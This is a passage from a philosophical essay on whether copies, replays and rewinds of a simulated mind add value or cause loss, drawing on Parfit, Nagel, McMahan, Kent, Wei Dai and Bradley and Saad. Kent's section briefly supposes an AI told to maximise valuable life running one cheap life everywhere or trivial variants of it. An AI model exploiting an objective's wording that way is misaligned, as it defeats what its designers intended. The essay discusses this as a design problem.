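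Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll note that just after the measurement, before Alice has seen the result, her copies are in the same conscious state, and each can wonder which branch it is on. They argue that the Born rule gives the only reasonable odds. They build on the work of the philosopher Adam Elga, who argues that if you know there are N copies of your present state, you should give each a probability of 1/N of being you. With three copies, you should prefer an event that rewards two of them to one that rewards only one.

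On the Ignore-Copies view, the question "Which copy am I?" makes no sense while the copies are identical, so Sebens and Carroll's explanation of the Born rule does not work. This does not refute the view, because the rule may have another explanation, or many-worlds may be false. A commenter raised a more worrying problem, which the forum post's author came to accept. If a quantum device generates random programs for a computer, then on the many-worlds interpretation every program that fits in the computer runs on some branch. Anyone who accepts both Ignore-Copies and many-worlds would have to conclude, as in Bostrom's infinite universe, that nothing we do affects which experiences occur. The author now hopes that the two views are not both true.

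### One copy for certain or a small chance of a hundred

Even if we can count copies, we still have to decide what the extra ones are worth. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) imagines learning that humanity lives in a simulation and that a hundred identical copies of it are running in perfect step. The organisation that maintains them has almost run out of money. It can shut down ninety-nine copies and keep one until the end of the universe, or it can bet everything on a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all hundred and a 99% chance of keeping none.

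Keeping one copy for certain gives an expected total of one copy, and so does a gamble with a 1% chance of 100 copies and a 99% chance of none. A utilitarian who gives every copy full value should be indifferent between them. Wei Dai prefers the certainty and guesses that most people would too. He explains this by the intuition, which he calls "identical copy immortality," that destroying other copies or creating more makes little difference as long as one lives on.

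The reply that people who choose the certainty are just risk-averse may be circular. People usually avoid gambling with money because the first hundred dollars they own does more for them than the last hundred. If risk aversion works the same way here, the first copy must be worth more than the hundredth, which is what we were trying to explain.

The preference does not show that extra copies are worthless, either. Suppose the first copy is worth 1 and every further copy is worth some fixed fraction of that:

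| Value of each copy after the first | Keeping one copy | The gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 × 99.01 ≈ 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 × 50.5 ≈ 0.51 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |

Any discount, even one per cent, is enough to favour keeping one copy. Someone who has only a slight doubt that all copies count in full should still choose to keep one.

Someone might also prefer to keep one copy because they are averse to risk, even if they think every copy is worth the same. To test for this, we could replace the hundred copies with a hundred different worlds, each with different people, and choose the survivor by lottery. Each world would then have a 1% chance of surviving under either plan. Many people would probably still prefer to keep one, because the gamble will most likely leave nobody alive. If so, some of the original preference comes from a fear of losing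 everyone rather than from the copies being identical.

A commenter on Wei Dai's post suggests that the preference is selfish, because we care more about our own survival than a perfect copy's. But your own simulation has a 1% chance of continuing under either plan, and the plans differ only in whether any copy survives, so this kind of selfishness gives no reason to prefer either.

Another commenter adds fifty more copies, which somebody richer will certainly keep running. Indifference between the two plans now seems more reasonable, but people who value every copy and people who value only the first would both be indifferent. A third option would distinguish them, in which the organisation turns off all its servers and spends the money on a good time. If extra copies add nothing, this is just as good, since fifty copies are safe elsewhere, so anyone who objects thinks that extra copies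 have some value.

Identical copy immortality gives an odd result when the instances are of different ages. Suppose the first instance is at the end of day 10 and the second is a week behind, at the end of day 3. If the operator stops the first, the second will reach the same state a week later and continue to day 11, so the first instance's life in effect resumes after a week's pause. If the operator stops the second instead, nobody will resume from day 3, because the first has already lived the following week. So if the consolation is that an identical copy will *go on* from here, the first instance has more of it than the second.

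Wei Dai admits that the intuition is weaker for copies on other quantum branches and weaker still for copies in other possible worlds, and he has no theory of why. Until someone can explain this, we can't be sure that the intuition applies in full to a copy that is a week behind.

### Many lives for Alice or one life each for many people

Kent approaches the same problem by asking which lives to create. In the thought experiment, Alice, Bob and several others are twenty-one and terminally ill, but their brains are healthy and there is just enough time to scan them. We can run Alice's emulated life N times, or run one life each for N different people, with the lives in parallel or in series in either case. All the lives would be equally good, and none would affect the outside world.

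If each life has value V and values add up, all four options are worth NV. It would then make sense to choose N Alices, since that takes one scan instead of N. Kent doubts this and distinguishes two ways it could be wrong. *Replication futility* is the view that N runs of Alice's life are worth no more than one. *Replication inferiority* is the weaker view that they are worth less than N different lives.

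He argues that it makes no difference whether the lives run in series or in parallel. He stipulates that all the lives will finish, which rules out the risk that a catastrophe would interrupt a long series. All the emulations also start with the memories of people alive today, whenever they run, so we can't favor our contemporaries on the grounds that we have more in common with them. Without these differences, it is hard to see why it should matter that one life comes after another.

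Relativity gives some support to this. Two runs can be so far apart that no signal could travel between them, yet slightly delaying one can bring it within reach of a signal from the other. Someone who thinks parallel runs share one experience but successive runs do not would have to say that such a delay splits one experience into two. *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States* (2020) likewise treats repeating a conscious state as much the same as copying it to a later point in space and time. If Kent is right, the lag between our two instances should not affect the value of the repeated week, and anything we conclude about synchronised copies should apply to that week too.

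According to futility, once Alice's life is part of the universe, running it again adds nothing, even for Alice. Kent points out that one can believe this while accepting that each run has its own experiences, so Duplication does not rule it out. Futility is a natural view if we look at the universe from outside, as a collection of things worth having, because a library gains little from a second copy of a novel. But each Alice, unlike a novel, enjoys her life, and the comparison leaves out that enjoyment, which was supposed to make the emulations worthwhile.

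Inferiority is easier to defend, but the usual explanation of diminishing value does not work. The eleventh orange is worth less than the first because we get tired of oranges. Nobody outside the simulation meets any of the Alices, so nobody there can get tired of them, and Alice cannot get tired of her life because in each run she remembers no other. Kent still thinks a universe with a billion identical Alices would be less good than one with a billion different people. He also says he would be glad of an extra year of emulated life, but his gratitude would be muted at best for a promise to repeat the same year in other emulations.

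Fairness could explain part of this. We might think it unjust to give Alice N lives and Bob none. But fairness is no objection to a replay in the twenty-day example, where all the days belong to the same mind and no one else is waiting to be run.

A commenter on Wei Dai's post turns the muted gratitude into a rule, suggesting that an AI should value its copies' experiences by taking their average. In the commenter's example, an AI can pay 10 units to see a film that is worth 100 to it. For 1,000 units, the cinema will make ten thousand copies of the AI, show them all the film, and merge them afterwards. If the copies' enjoyment adds up, the second offer is worth a million units, but the commenter thinks a sane AI would decline it. However, averaging also dilutes pain. If nine copies enjoy the film and the tenth is tortured, the rule counts the torture at a tenth of its weight.

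Kent also looks to Parfit for an answer. Parfit considered dividing into two people who would both carry on his life. He noted that this would double the years ahead but concluded that it would be about as good as ordinary survival. Kent takes this as a sign that Parfit leaned towards futility. But Parfit's two successors would live different lives, with different friends and projects. If his judgement showed that repeated lives add nothing, it would also show that an extra, different life adds almost nothing, which is much harder to believe. Parfit was asking how good the division would be for the person who divides, and the division might be better overall even if it is no better for that person.

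Some of the disagreement probably comes from the examples, since Bostrom asks about copying pain and Kent asks about repeating good lives. The view that repeated pain counts in full and repeated pleasure counts for nothing would have a surprising consequence. Suppose the week from day 4 to day 10 contains nine units of pleasure and two of pain, for a total of seven. The replay would then be worth minus two. The second instance's remaining life would be worth eight units and the first instance's would be worth ten, so the operator should stop the second instance, even though the week it would replay contains more pleasure than pain.

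### Lives that are almost the same

Exact repetition is easily disrupted. In the discussion of *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?*, one person says that lost network packets, memory errors and software upgrades could make two simulations diverge. Another replies that multiplayer games such as StarCraft already keep simulations on distant computers exactly synchronized, and that operators could pause both simulations to correct any errors. Even so, a view about the value of lives should not depend on whether these corrections always work.

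Kent therefore considers repeats with tiny glitches. Once or twice in a life, one point in Alice's visual field is briefly a slightly different shade, with no further consequences. A glitch like this would hardly change the value of a single life. So if an exact repeat adds nothing, a repeat with such a glitch can add very little. Kent extends this to differences that last a lifetime, such as seeing red slightly differently, as long as they have no other significant effect on experience.

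His practical concern is an AI instructed to create as much valuable life as possible. If every repeat counts in full, it might find the life that takes the fewest resources to run and run it everywhere. If exact repeats count for nothing, it might run trivial variations of that life instead. To prevent this, we would need to give it a measure of the distance between two lives and a rule for using that measure. Under the rule, lives closer than some small ε would differ in value by less than δ(ε), which shrinks to zero as ε does. The rule would also have to limit the value of a *group* of lives according to how close its members are, because knowing that two lives are equally good does not tell us what they are worth together.

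A measure of the distance between lives is dangerous if we apply it to people who exist now. Kent warns that others could use it to dehumanise groups they dislike, and suggests we might treat the distance between any two living humans as infinite. But he doubts that this would avoid the problem forever. If the space of possible lives is bounded in the right way, a large enough population must contain two lives that are as close as you like.

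The argument also assumes that the glitch has no lasting effects. *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) suggests that this is unlikely for minds like ours. Even if two replicas' experiences differ only in that one sees a 0 and the other a 1, their moods and later behaviour will probably differ slightly. In the twenty-day example, a bird that sings on day 4 of the second run may have little effect by that evening but a large one by day 20. So the glitch argument can discount a near-repeat only while the two runs stay close.

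### What information a deletion destroys

One possible explanation for all these discounts is that information is what matters. On this view, deleting a mind is as bad as losing whatever information it alone contained. A commenter on Wei Dai's post imagines a teleporter that makes fifty redundant copies of a traveller and erases forty-nine on arrival. The commenter thinks those forty-nine matter only as far as they differ from the one that remains. By the same reasoning, if eight people have to die from a group of nine identical Bobs and one Alice, all eight should be Bobs.

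Measuring a person's worth by how much information it takes to describe them, once we have described everybody else, works well for near-copies. The problem is that it makes eccentrics count for more than conventional people. Another commenter suggests a cut-off. Two copies would count as slightly more than one person when they begin to diverge, and for more as their differences grow, until they count as two. Further differences would add nothing. This proposal is right in outline, but nobody in the discussion says where the cut-off should be.

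We can test the information view on two instances of different ages by asking what an operator could recover after deleting either one. Suppose the first instance is at the end of day 10, the second is at the end of day 3, and there are no other copies or records. If the operator deletes the first, nothing is permanently lost, because the second will reach the day 10 state again after running for another week. If the world were not self-contained, the operator would also need a recording of the inputs.

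If the operator deletes the second instance, it may be impossible to recover the day 3 state, because ordinary computation discards information. When a program adds 7 and 5 and stores only the 12, nobody can tell from the result that it did not add 8 and 4. Similarly, many different day 3 states could lead to the same day 10 state, and by day 10 the mind will have forgotten most of what it noticed a week earlier. So on the information view, deleting the later instance loses less, even though it has more memories. A computer that used only reversible operations would remove this difference, because the operator could run the day 10 state backwards to day 3.

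The result holds only until the two instances diverge. If an outsider talks to the first instance on day 8 and keeps no recording, the second instance cannot reconstruct the conversation, and deleting the first destroys information that exists nowhere else. From then on, either deletion loses information, and which deletion loses more depends on what happened to each instance.

This reasoning also raises a more serious problem for the information view. If the day 3 state determines the day 10 state, it also determines the day 20 state, so the file implies the rest of the life before anybody has lived it. On the information view, replaying days 4 to 10 adds nothing because the information already exists. By the same argument, running days 11 to 20 for the first time adds nothing either. An operator could store the file, never run it again, and lose no information. If that would be a loss to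 the mind, the view doesn't account for the value of living those days.

One commenter favours measuring information or complexity, but this has other difficulties. A cloud of gas contains an enormous amount of information, and a completely still universe might score better than one in which anything happened. The commenter suggests measuring the computation performed instead. This would give days 11 to 20 some value, because no computer has worked them out yet. But we would still have to decide whether performing the same computation twice counts twice, which was the original question.

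### Replaying a week from stored results

So far, a replay has meant doing the computation again, but the operator could instead look up some of the results from the first run. In the blog post *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, the computer scientist John Regehr asks how much of the computation could be replaced this way before the simulation stopped being a simulation.

Regehr's example is the Game of Life, in which every cell on a grid switches on or off according to the state of its neighbours. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so for several steps the middle of a large square depends only on what is inside the square. An algorithm called Hashlife stores these outcomes and reuses them whenever the same pattern appears. It can skip many steps at once and advance different parts of the grid to different times. A conscious being in the grid could not notice any of this,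 because the rules of its world would be the same.

Regehr then asks whether, if we can skip a few steps and we know how a simulated universe ends, we could replace its first state directly with its last. This seems to differ from Hashlife only in degree, yet it is hard to believe that anybody lived in between. Regehr prefers the explanation that every universe mathematics can describe already exists, so running a simulation only gives us a view of it. Deletion would then never deprive a simulated being of anything, and few people will accept that just to solve a puzzle about stored results.

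In his account of unreliable computers, Bostrom argues that a computer runs a program only if its parts are disposed to respond to their inputs in the right way. A machine that looked up every multiplication in a table would arguably still run the program, since a different input would lead it to a different entry. A machine that loaded the second instance's states one after another from a recording would not, because each state would appear whether or not the one before it had. Other machines could fall between these two, looking up a second, an hour or a day at a time, and Bostrom's account gives no exact point at which experience stops.

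A commenter on Regehr's post proposes that an event has been simulated if we could retrieve information about it. By that standard, the second instance's week has been simulated, because the first run produced a record of it. But we can't tell from this standard whether the week happens *again* when the operator reads the record.

The simplest shortcut is to skip the whole week by overwriting the second instance's day 3 state with a copy of the first instance's day 10 state. The resulting mind would remember the week perfectly and continue to day 11. If replayed days have no value, skipping them takes nothing from the second instance and may even benefit it by saving time. If they are worth as much as the original days, skipping them deprives it of a week of life, even though it would remember living that week. The operator cannot find out which the second instance would prefer without ending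 the replay, because asking would introduce a new input.

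## Theories of death and identity applied to earlier and later instances

Whether skipping the replayed week would be bad for the second instance depends on why losing part of a life is bad. According to the usual explanation, the *deprivation account*, death is bad for someone because of the good life it takes from them.

### What each instance would miss

In the twenty-day example, the later instance would miss ten days if the operator stopped it, and the earlier one would miss seventeen. Thomas Nagel (1970), in *Death*, similarly compares Keats, whose death he puts at 24, with Tolstoy, who died at 82. Both will be dead forever, but Keats lost more because he missed many years that Tolstoy had. The earlier instance is in Keats's position, so the deprivation account seems to favour it, as total runtime does.

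Neither instance would feel the loss. The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought this was enough to make death harmless, because he held that only unpleasant sensation is bad for us. Nagel replies that if your friends betray you, this is a misfortune for you even if you never find out. His main example is an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. The patient is in much the same state as he was at three months old, when nobody pitied him. We pity him now because of the person he was and the person he could have been.

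In "Death", Nagel describes a brain injury that reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant. He calls this a catastrophe partly because it cancels the man's natural development. Rewinding an adult mind to a backup from infancy would have much the same result, except that the infant can grow up again. The adult is gone in both cases, but after a rewind somebody can still have most of the life he would have had.

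Who loses what depends on whether the two instances are the same person. If they are two people, the later one stands to lose ten days and the earlier one seventeen. If they are one person running twice, that person gets days 11 to 20 whichever instance the operator stops, and only the repeated week is at stake. Someone who agrees with Epicurus could argue that stopping the later instance is therefore never very bad, because either the earlier instance is somebody else and nobody is left to suffer the loss, or it is the same person, who has only forgotten a week.

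Nagel answers the first half of this dilemma by saying that a person can suffer a loss without existing afterwards. We identify him by his history and his possibilities, and we can say what he would have had. But Nagel also thinks that one person's possible lives can branch from a common beginning. He has in mind alternatives, only one of which will happen. On a computer, two of them can happen at once, and his essay does not settle whether they would then belong to one person or two.

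### Starting late and stopping early

On the deprivation account, death is bad for us because of the years we miss. The Roman poet Lucretius raised a problem for this view. Nobody minds not having existed before birth, so if the time after death is no different, we should not mind that either. Cyr, in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*, turns this into an argument with two premises: nonexistence before birth is not bad for us, and it does not differ in any relevant way from nonexistence after death. If both are true, death is not bad for us. The argument puts pressure on the deprivation account because we also miss years by being born late.

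With people, comparing a late start to an early end is always rough, because a life that began in 1800 would have been nothing like a life that ended in 2100. With a simulated mind, we can make the comparison exact. Suppose the computer will shut down for good at the end of clock day 20. The earlier instance starts at the beginning of clock day 11, so it lives days 4 to 13 of the simulated life and misses days 14 to 20. It would have reached day 20 if the operator had started it on clock day 4. Now suppose the computer remains available until clock day 27, but the operator stops the instance at the end of clock day 20. It again lives days 4 to 13 and misses days 14 to 20. The instance misses the same seven days in both cases, so it is hard to see why only the early stop should be bad.

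The shutdown date matters because, without one, a late start would only move the same life to later dates. Jeremy Simon answers Lucretius in a similar way, arguing that an earlier birth would not guarantee us more life, whereas a later death would. Witonsky and Whitman (2018) dispute this answer in *Objections to Jeremy Simon's Response to Lucretius's Symmetry Argument*. Either way, Simon's answer does not help with our example, because the operator knows that an earlier start would have added a week.

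Nagel himself replies that late birth takes nothing from us, because nobody could have been born substantially earlier and still been the same person. Cyr objects that this requires an implausibly strict view of what is essential to a person, and borrows an example from the philosopher John Martin Fischer. If a clinic freezes a fertilised egg and thaws it years later, the person who grows from it could have been born sooner. A saved state is a simpler example, because the operator could have loaded the file a week earlier and the mind would have had the same thoughts in the same order. Nagel's reply still holds for the time before the file existed, because nobody could have loaded the day 3 state on clock day 1, but it fails for any later time.

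The view that a run with a different starting time is a different run, and therefore a different subject, implies that even a one-second delay would produce a different subject. It also implies that leaving a mind in storage for a century would be harmless by definition.

Nagel was not satisfied with his reply either. In a note, he describes a fantasy of Robert Nozick's in which people grow from spores that existed long before they were born. Scientists discover how to hatch the spores early, producing people with thousands of years of life ahead of them. Being born late then seems to deprive someone of life. Yet Nagel thinks regret about this would feel different from the way many people feel about death, and he suspects the difference has to do with our attitudes to the past and the future.

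Frederik Kaufman tries to defend Nagel's first idea by distinguishing two senses of "person". In the thin sense, a person is whatever makes someone the individual they are, perhaps a brain or a soul, while in the thick sense a person includes their memories, character and attachments. Kaufman grants that the thin person could have existed earlier, but says that when we think of death we care about the thick person. If the thin person had existed earlier, their history would have been different, so the thick person would not have existed.

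This works for Shriya, whose August restart gives her different news and friends than she would have had in April, but not for a deterministic mind in a self-contained world, whose memories and attachments would be the same whenever it started. Cyr also doubts that we care only about the thick person, since a poor education can be bad for a child even if a good one would have made the child a very different thick person.

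Anthony Brueckner and John Martin Fischer take up Nagel's other idea in *Why is death bad?* (1986). They imagine a hospital patient testing a drug that gives an hour of intense pleasure and then erases the memory of it. The patient doesn't know whether the hour was yesterday or will be tomorrow, and clearly hopes it will be tomorrow. They conclude that death deprives us of something we care about, whereas late birth deprives us of something we are indifferent to. After critics pointed out that Lucretius was asking whether we *should* have these attitudes, Brueckner and Fischer added that the attitudes are rational.

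Their reply does not depend on whether anybody could have existed earlier, so it has the best chance of working for software. But it does depend on what counts as the future. *Death's Badness and Time-Relativity* quotes a later version of their principle, on which it is rational to care about pleasant experiences *after the time of one's death*. Measured by clock time, this separates the two cases. If the operator stops the instance on clock day 20, the days it loses by being stopped would have come after day 20, while the days it lost by starting late would already have been over.

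To the instance itself, though, days 14 to 20 are ahead in both cases. On day 13, when it learns about the late start, it will think that it has lost days it was looking forward to, not that it missed some pleasure in its past. So Brueckner and Fischer's reply works if "the future" means what is later on the clock, but not if it means what is later in the mind's own life.

Johansson objects more generally, in *Past and Future Non-Existence*, that avoiding torture is good for you even if it is somehow not rational for you to care about the torture, provided that it would have been rational to care had it happened. Likewise, if you had been born earlier, it would have been rational to care about the extra pleasures you would have had. Tisi (2023), in *Against Brueckner and Fisher's solution to the Lucretian Symmetry Argument*, argues that late birth can be bad for us if we could have existed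 earlier. A mind stored in a file plainly meets that condition.

Fred Feldman accepts that late birth is bad. Cyr finds this hard to believe about his own birth, as most of us probably would about ours. It is much easier to believe that starting late is bad for a file that sits idle for a week while the shutdown date approaches. *Brueckner and Fischer on the Evil of Death* (2011) suggests that nonexistence before birth may also be bad, though less bad than nonexistence after death. None of these answers gives us a reason to care less about an instance because it is early in its life.

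### Dividing, branching and forgetting

We still have to decide whether one instance's survival makes up for the other's end. According to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the answer does not depend on whether the two are the same person.

Parfit imagines a man whose body is dying. Surgeons divide his brain and put each half into the healthy body of one of his two identical brothers. In a passage quoted in University of Notre Dame course notes, each resulting person believes he is the original man, seems to remember the man's life and has his character. If only one half had survived the operation, we would say that the man had survived, since people have lived on after losing half their brain. It would be odd if he died just because the other half survived as well. But he can't be identical to two different people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other.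 Parfit concludes that the man has everything worth wanting in survival without being identical to anyone afterwards, because what matters is psychological continuity.

One could resist the argument by saying that there were two people all along, or that dividing is fatal. But if a second success would kill the man, he should pay the surgeons to destroy one half of his brain, and it is difficult to explain why he should.

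Parfit then imagines a machine on Earth that scans him and builds a replica on Mars without destroying the original. He can talk to the replica, and when he pinches himself, the replica feels nothing. Then he learns that he will die of a heart attack in a few days, while the replica will live for another forty years. This is the *Branch-Line Case*, so named because Parfit on Earth is on a short branch that will soon end. The replica will look after his children and finish his book. Parfit (1987) says that his prospect is "about as good as ordinary survival," although it seems natural to think it is almost as bad as ordinary death.

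Most people find this hard to accept, so Parfit compares it with something that really happens. In a passage reproduced on a page of quotations called *amnesia*, he describes sleeping pills he has taken. After taking one, he may stay awake for an hour, but in the morning he will remember nothing of the second half of it. During that half-hour he is on a branch line, because the man who wakes up will continue from Parfit as he was before it began, and nobody will continue from Parfit as he is during it. If he decides how to solve a problem in that time, he has to write himself a letter about it, as if to someone else. Yet people take such pills without thinking that they are about to die.

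Stopping a later instance and continuing from an earlier state is like taking a sleeping pill that erases the memory of the half-hour before sleep. If the earlier state is a week old, the later instance can leave messages, but its thoughts from that week will not carry over. If forgetting the half-hour before sleep is a small loss, rewinding an instance by half an hour should be a small loss too, and rewinding it by a week a somewhat larger one.

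Pruss (2015) argues in *personal identity memory and fission* that anyone who bases identity on memory has to treat forgetting and dividing alike. When you forget a dream, both the dreamer and the person who wakes up remember going to bed, but the person who wakes up does not remember being the dreamer. Your memories have therefore divided into two branches. If dividing were fatal, you would die every time you had a dream and forgot it. Pruss concludes that someone who holds this view of identity should not think that dividing kills.

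Pruss (2020) tests the obvious way to distinguish forgetting from death, which is to say that real division needs both branches to exist at the same time. In his example, Bob travels to midnight in a time machine, keeps drinking in it until 2 a.m. and passes out. The machine then takes him back to midnight and leaves him in his bed, with no memory of the last two hours. Between midnight and 2 a.m., Bob is both drinking in the machine and asleep in bed, but it is hard to believe that this overlap turns a forgotten evening into a death. If Pruss is right, it also makes no difference whether the operator runs the two instances side by side or stops the later one before starting the earlier one.

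Parfit's view reverses the ranking we got by counting missed days. In the example, the later instance has lived for a week since the saved state, and nobody will continue from that week if the operator stops it. The earlier instance has only just started. The later instance developed from the state the earlier one is in now, so the earlier one already has a successor, and stopping it now destroys nothing that Parfit thinks important. On the deprivation account, though, it loses seventeen days. Even if the two views agree on how good those days would be, they disagree about whether to count what the stopped instance would have gone on to do or what the remaining instance would lack.

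The earlier instance starts to have something to lose if its inputs differ from those of the original run. If it talks to a visitor for two days, for example, it is on a separate two-day branch. In an exact replay, the earlier instance will reach the day 10 state anyway, which might comfort the later one. But this new day 10 state will not be an effect of the old one, since both come from the state saved on day 3. Parfit allows almost any kind of causal link to carry continuity, but these two states are exactly alike without any causal link between them.

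### An instance with no successor

The later instance could object that the pill is as misleading a comparison as Hanson's forgotten party. Someone who takes the pill wakes up with the same brain, but nothing further happens to the later instance once the operator stops it.

We can test this by asking what each instance should fear. Suppose you have taken the pill and then learn that whoever wakes up in your bed tomorrow will be in agony. You would be terrified, even though that person won't remember the news. But if the later instance learns that somebody plans to hurt the earlier one, it might feel sorry for that instance, as it would for a close relative, without expecting to feel any pain itself.

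An older thought experiment seems to support this reaction. In the version in University of Notre Dame course materials, you are in pain, and a surgeon tells you he will make you believe you are Napoleon, give you apparent memories of Napoleon's life, and finally change your character to match. You would have no reason to expect any of this to stop the pain. If so, what we expect to feel does not depend only on our memories and character, and sharing most of them with an instance elsewhere is not enough reason to expect to feel what it feels.

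Parfit would reply that this fear assumes a deeper fact about who will have the pain, beyond the facts about brains and minds, and that there is no such fact. His argument weakens the protest, because people shown a gradual series of such operations cannot say where they would stop being the patient. But it gives the later instance no more reason to expect to experience the earlier one's day 4. If there is no deeper fact, perhaps we should worry less about death in general, rather than feel especially reassured by a copy.

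The surgeon's patient keeps his brain, but it is less clear what a program has to keep. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that an object persists only if its earlier states cause its later states from within, which philosophers call immanent causation. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled and we put all the original matter back in the same arrangement, we would have made a replica. Weber thinks that gradually replacing a brain's neurons could therefore preserve a person, whereas building a new brain from a scan could not.

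By this standard, a mind restarted from a file may be a replica too, and its survival would be no use to the instance that stopped. But the standard is awkward to apply to software. A running program constantly overwrites its own state, and an ordinary computer may move it to a different part of memory, or out to a disk and back, without anyone noticing. If a simulated mind survives all that, we need a good argument that it cannot survive a restart from a file. The argument would also have to account for how much time is lost, because Parfit's pill erases the memory of half an hour and his branch line lasts a few days, and neither example shows how to judge a loss of twenty years.

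### Discounting a future by the strength of the tie

Schwitzgebel's suggestion that death might be a matter of degree requires a way to measure the degrees. Jeff McMahan has proposed one for ordinary deaths. McMahan (1988) refined the deprivation account to allow for psychological connectedness, and he developed the idea into the *time-relative interest account* in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). On this account, how bad it is to lose a future good depends on how good it would have been and how strongly the person who dies is connected to the person who would have enjoyed it.

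McMahan uses this to explain why the death of a twenty-year-old seems worse than the death of a newborn, even though the newborn loses more years. The newborn has no plans and will remember nothing of its present life, so its connection to the adult it would become is weak. He also imagines a twenty-year-old with a fatal disease. The only treatment would give her a long and happy life, but it would completely erase her memory and change her personality. McMahan expects most people to doubt that the treatment would be wise, although it would clearly be the better choice if only the number of happy years mattered.

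We can extend the account to two instances. If the operator stops one instance and the other continues, the loss to the stopped instance is its interest in its own future minus its interest in the other's future. McMahan gives no figures for this, so the ones below are only illustrative.

Suppose each instance has forty good years ahead, and its tie to a future year starts at a strength of 1 and falls by 0.01 for every year of growth in between. Over the forty years the tie falls to 0.6 and averages 0.8, so an instance's interest in its own future is worth 40 × 0.8, or 32 full years. Suppose also that rewinding weakens the tie twice as fast as growth, by 0.02 a year, because people who grow older keep some of their past, while a rewind removes the lost years completely.

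If the other instance is thirty years behind, every tie is weaker by 0.6. The average drops to 0.2, and the stopped instance's interest in that future is worth only eight years. It has lost the other twenty-four. With a gap of six hours, the same calculation gives a loss of less than five hours:

| Gap between the instances | Loss if the later one stops | Loss if the earlier one stops |
|---|---|---|
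| Six hours | 4.8 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Thirty years | 24 years | 12 years |
| No other instance | 32 years | 32 years |

So ending an instance is a little like forgetting an afternoon if its copy is a few hours behind, but close to an ordinary death if the copy is decades behind. This fits the reactions to Shriya's increasingly old backups and explains why a person might accept the pill but refuse McMahan's treatment.

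The comparison between the columns is much less secure. The later instance loses twice as much only because we assumed that forgetting weakens a tie twice as fast as growing does. We also assumed that both instances have the same time left. If they are instead twenty and fifty, and both will live to ninety, the younger one has seventy years ahead. Its interest in its own future rises to 45.5 years, and its loss if it stops rises from 12 to 25.5. The older one's loss is still 24, because its tie to the younger one's life drops to zero before the extra thirty years begin. On these figures, stopping the earlier instance is slightly worse, so the account does not imply that stopping either the earlier or the later instance is worse in general.

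McMahan would probably not extend it this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his view as "mindism," on which each of us is a mind and survives as long as that mind does. In his book, the mind's survival depends on the same brain continuing to function well enough to support consciousness. If something similar is true of computers, a stopped instance has no tie to an instance on another machine, however recently they separated, and every loss in the table becomes 32 years. The discount for a close copy depends on both Parfit's claim about what matters and McMahan's method of weighing it.

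### Each run as a subject of its own

All of these calculations measure what one instance loses by comparing it with another. One can object that this comparison is mistaken because, if both instances are conscious, each has its own experiences and its own next moment, and neither feels the good things that happen to the other. We do not think killing a man is less serious because his identical twin is alive, even if the twins lived together and thought alike until last week. On this view, each running instance has its own claim to continue, wherever it falls in the life they share.

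Bradley and Saad (2025) come close to this view in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, which lists ten ways in which making an AI system safe could wrong it if it has moral interests. They imagine a company that builds a brain emulation, Emma, from scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tests her, erases her memory when she chooses badly, and tests her again. It also regularly returns her to earlier states, because letting her sleep costs money and she works less well after about a hundred subjective years. Later, it develops short-lived copies that each solve one part of a problem and report back.

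Bradley and Saad say that this destroys many different people. They allow that a person might survive division, and even memory erasure, but they point out that the company routinely deletes copies of Emma entirely, "leaving no remnant of the past person." Ordinary morality treats destroying a person as a serious wrong unless there is a special justification, such as self-defence. The company can hardly claim self-defence, since many of the Emmas it destroys are too confused to threaten anyone and it created them knowing the risks.

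Their distinction between erasing a memory and deleting a person is less helpful for a rewind, which seems to do both. When the company returns Emma to last month's state, it deletes everything particular to this morning's Emma, but it leaves a remnant, since last month's Emma wakes up. Parfit would say that she has forgotten a month, while on the separate-subject view, one Emma has ended and another has begun.

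Bradley and Saad think that backups reduce the risk of wrongfully destroying minds only by wrongfully creating more of them. The company creates each Emma for its own purposes, knowing what it will do to her. They also ask how anyone would decide when to make a backup, and what would prevent the company from wrongfully destroying the backups in the end. Their point about creation is strong in Emma's case, where the restored copy faces more mistreatment, but weaker in ours, where we have assumed that the life is worth living.

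Another of their arguments matters more for the twenty-day example. A company might try to make up for Emma's suffering by giving her a great deal of pleasure. Bradley and Saad argue that even if this works within one life, it does not work across lives, because you cannot make up for stealing from one person by giving a present to a stranger. If the two instances are separate subjects, the survivor's good days ahead do not compensate the one that stops, and the subtraction in the table would be a mistake from the beginning.

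One difficulty with this view is that it has to give great weight to the difference between cancelling a restart and stopping the instance a second later. The instance would not have had time to finish a thought, yet on this view the operator has ended a subject with seventeen days to live. We cannot reduce the loss by comparing the instance with a newborn, as McMahan's account might suggest, because it woke up with the memories, plans and character of an adult.

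We would also need to know when one run ends and another begins. Nagel thinks that being frozen for three hundred years and then revived would be no misfortune, apart from the loss of one's family and friends. Pausing an instance at noon, saving it, and resuming it on the same computer at one o'clock seems equally harmless. But if the subject survives this, it can survive as a file, and it is hard to see why loading that file on a different computer would end it. If the operator then loads the file on both computers, the separate-subject view implies that at least one of the two subjects is new, although each wakes up as the original would have. Someone could answer that both are new and the original ended at noon, but then whether the original survives the pause depends on whether the operator also loads the file on a second computer.

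Even if we accept that each instance has its own claim, we can't yet say which one to keep. Perhaps the two claims are equal simply because each instance is a conscious subject that wants to go on. The operator should then toss a coin, as we might if two strangers needed the same medicine. Or perhaps a claim is stronger the more good life it protects. The operator should then keep the earlier instance, because it has seventeen days left and the later one has ten. Their order wouldn't matter, since the same reasoning would favour the later instance if it had thirty days left.

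## Arguments and surveys on whether past experience counts for less

In the twenty-day example, the earlier instance has seventeen days ahead of it, but the later instance already remembers the first seven. If past experience counts for less than future experience, those seven days might seem to deserve less weight. Most of us seem to care less about a pain or pleasure once it is over, though philosophers disagree about whether we should.

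### Ten hours yesterday or one hour today

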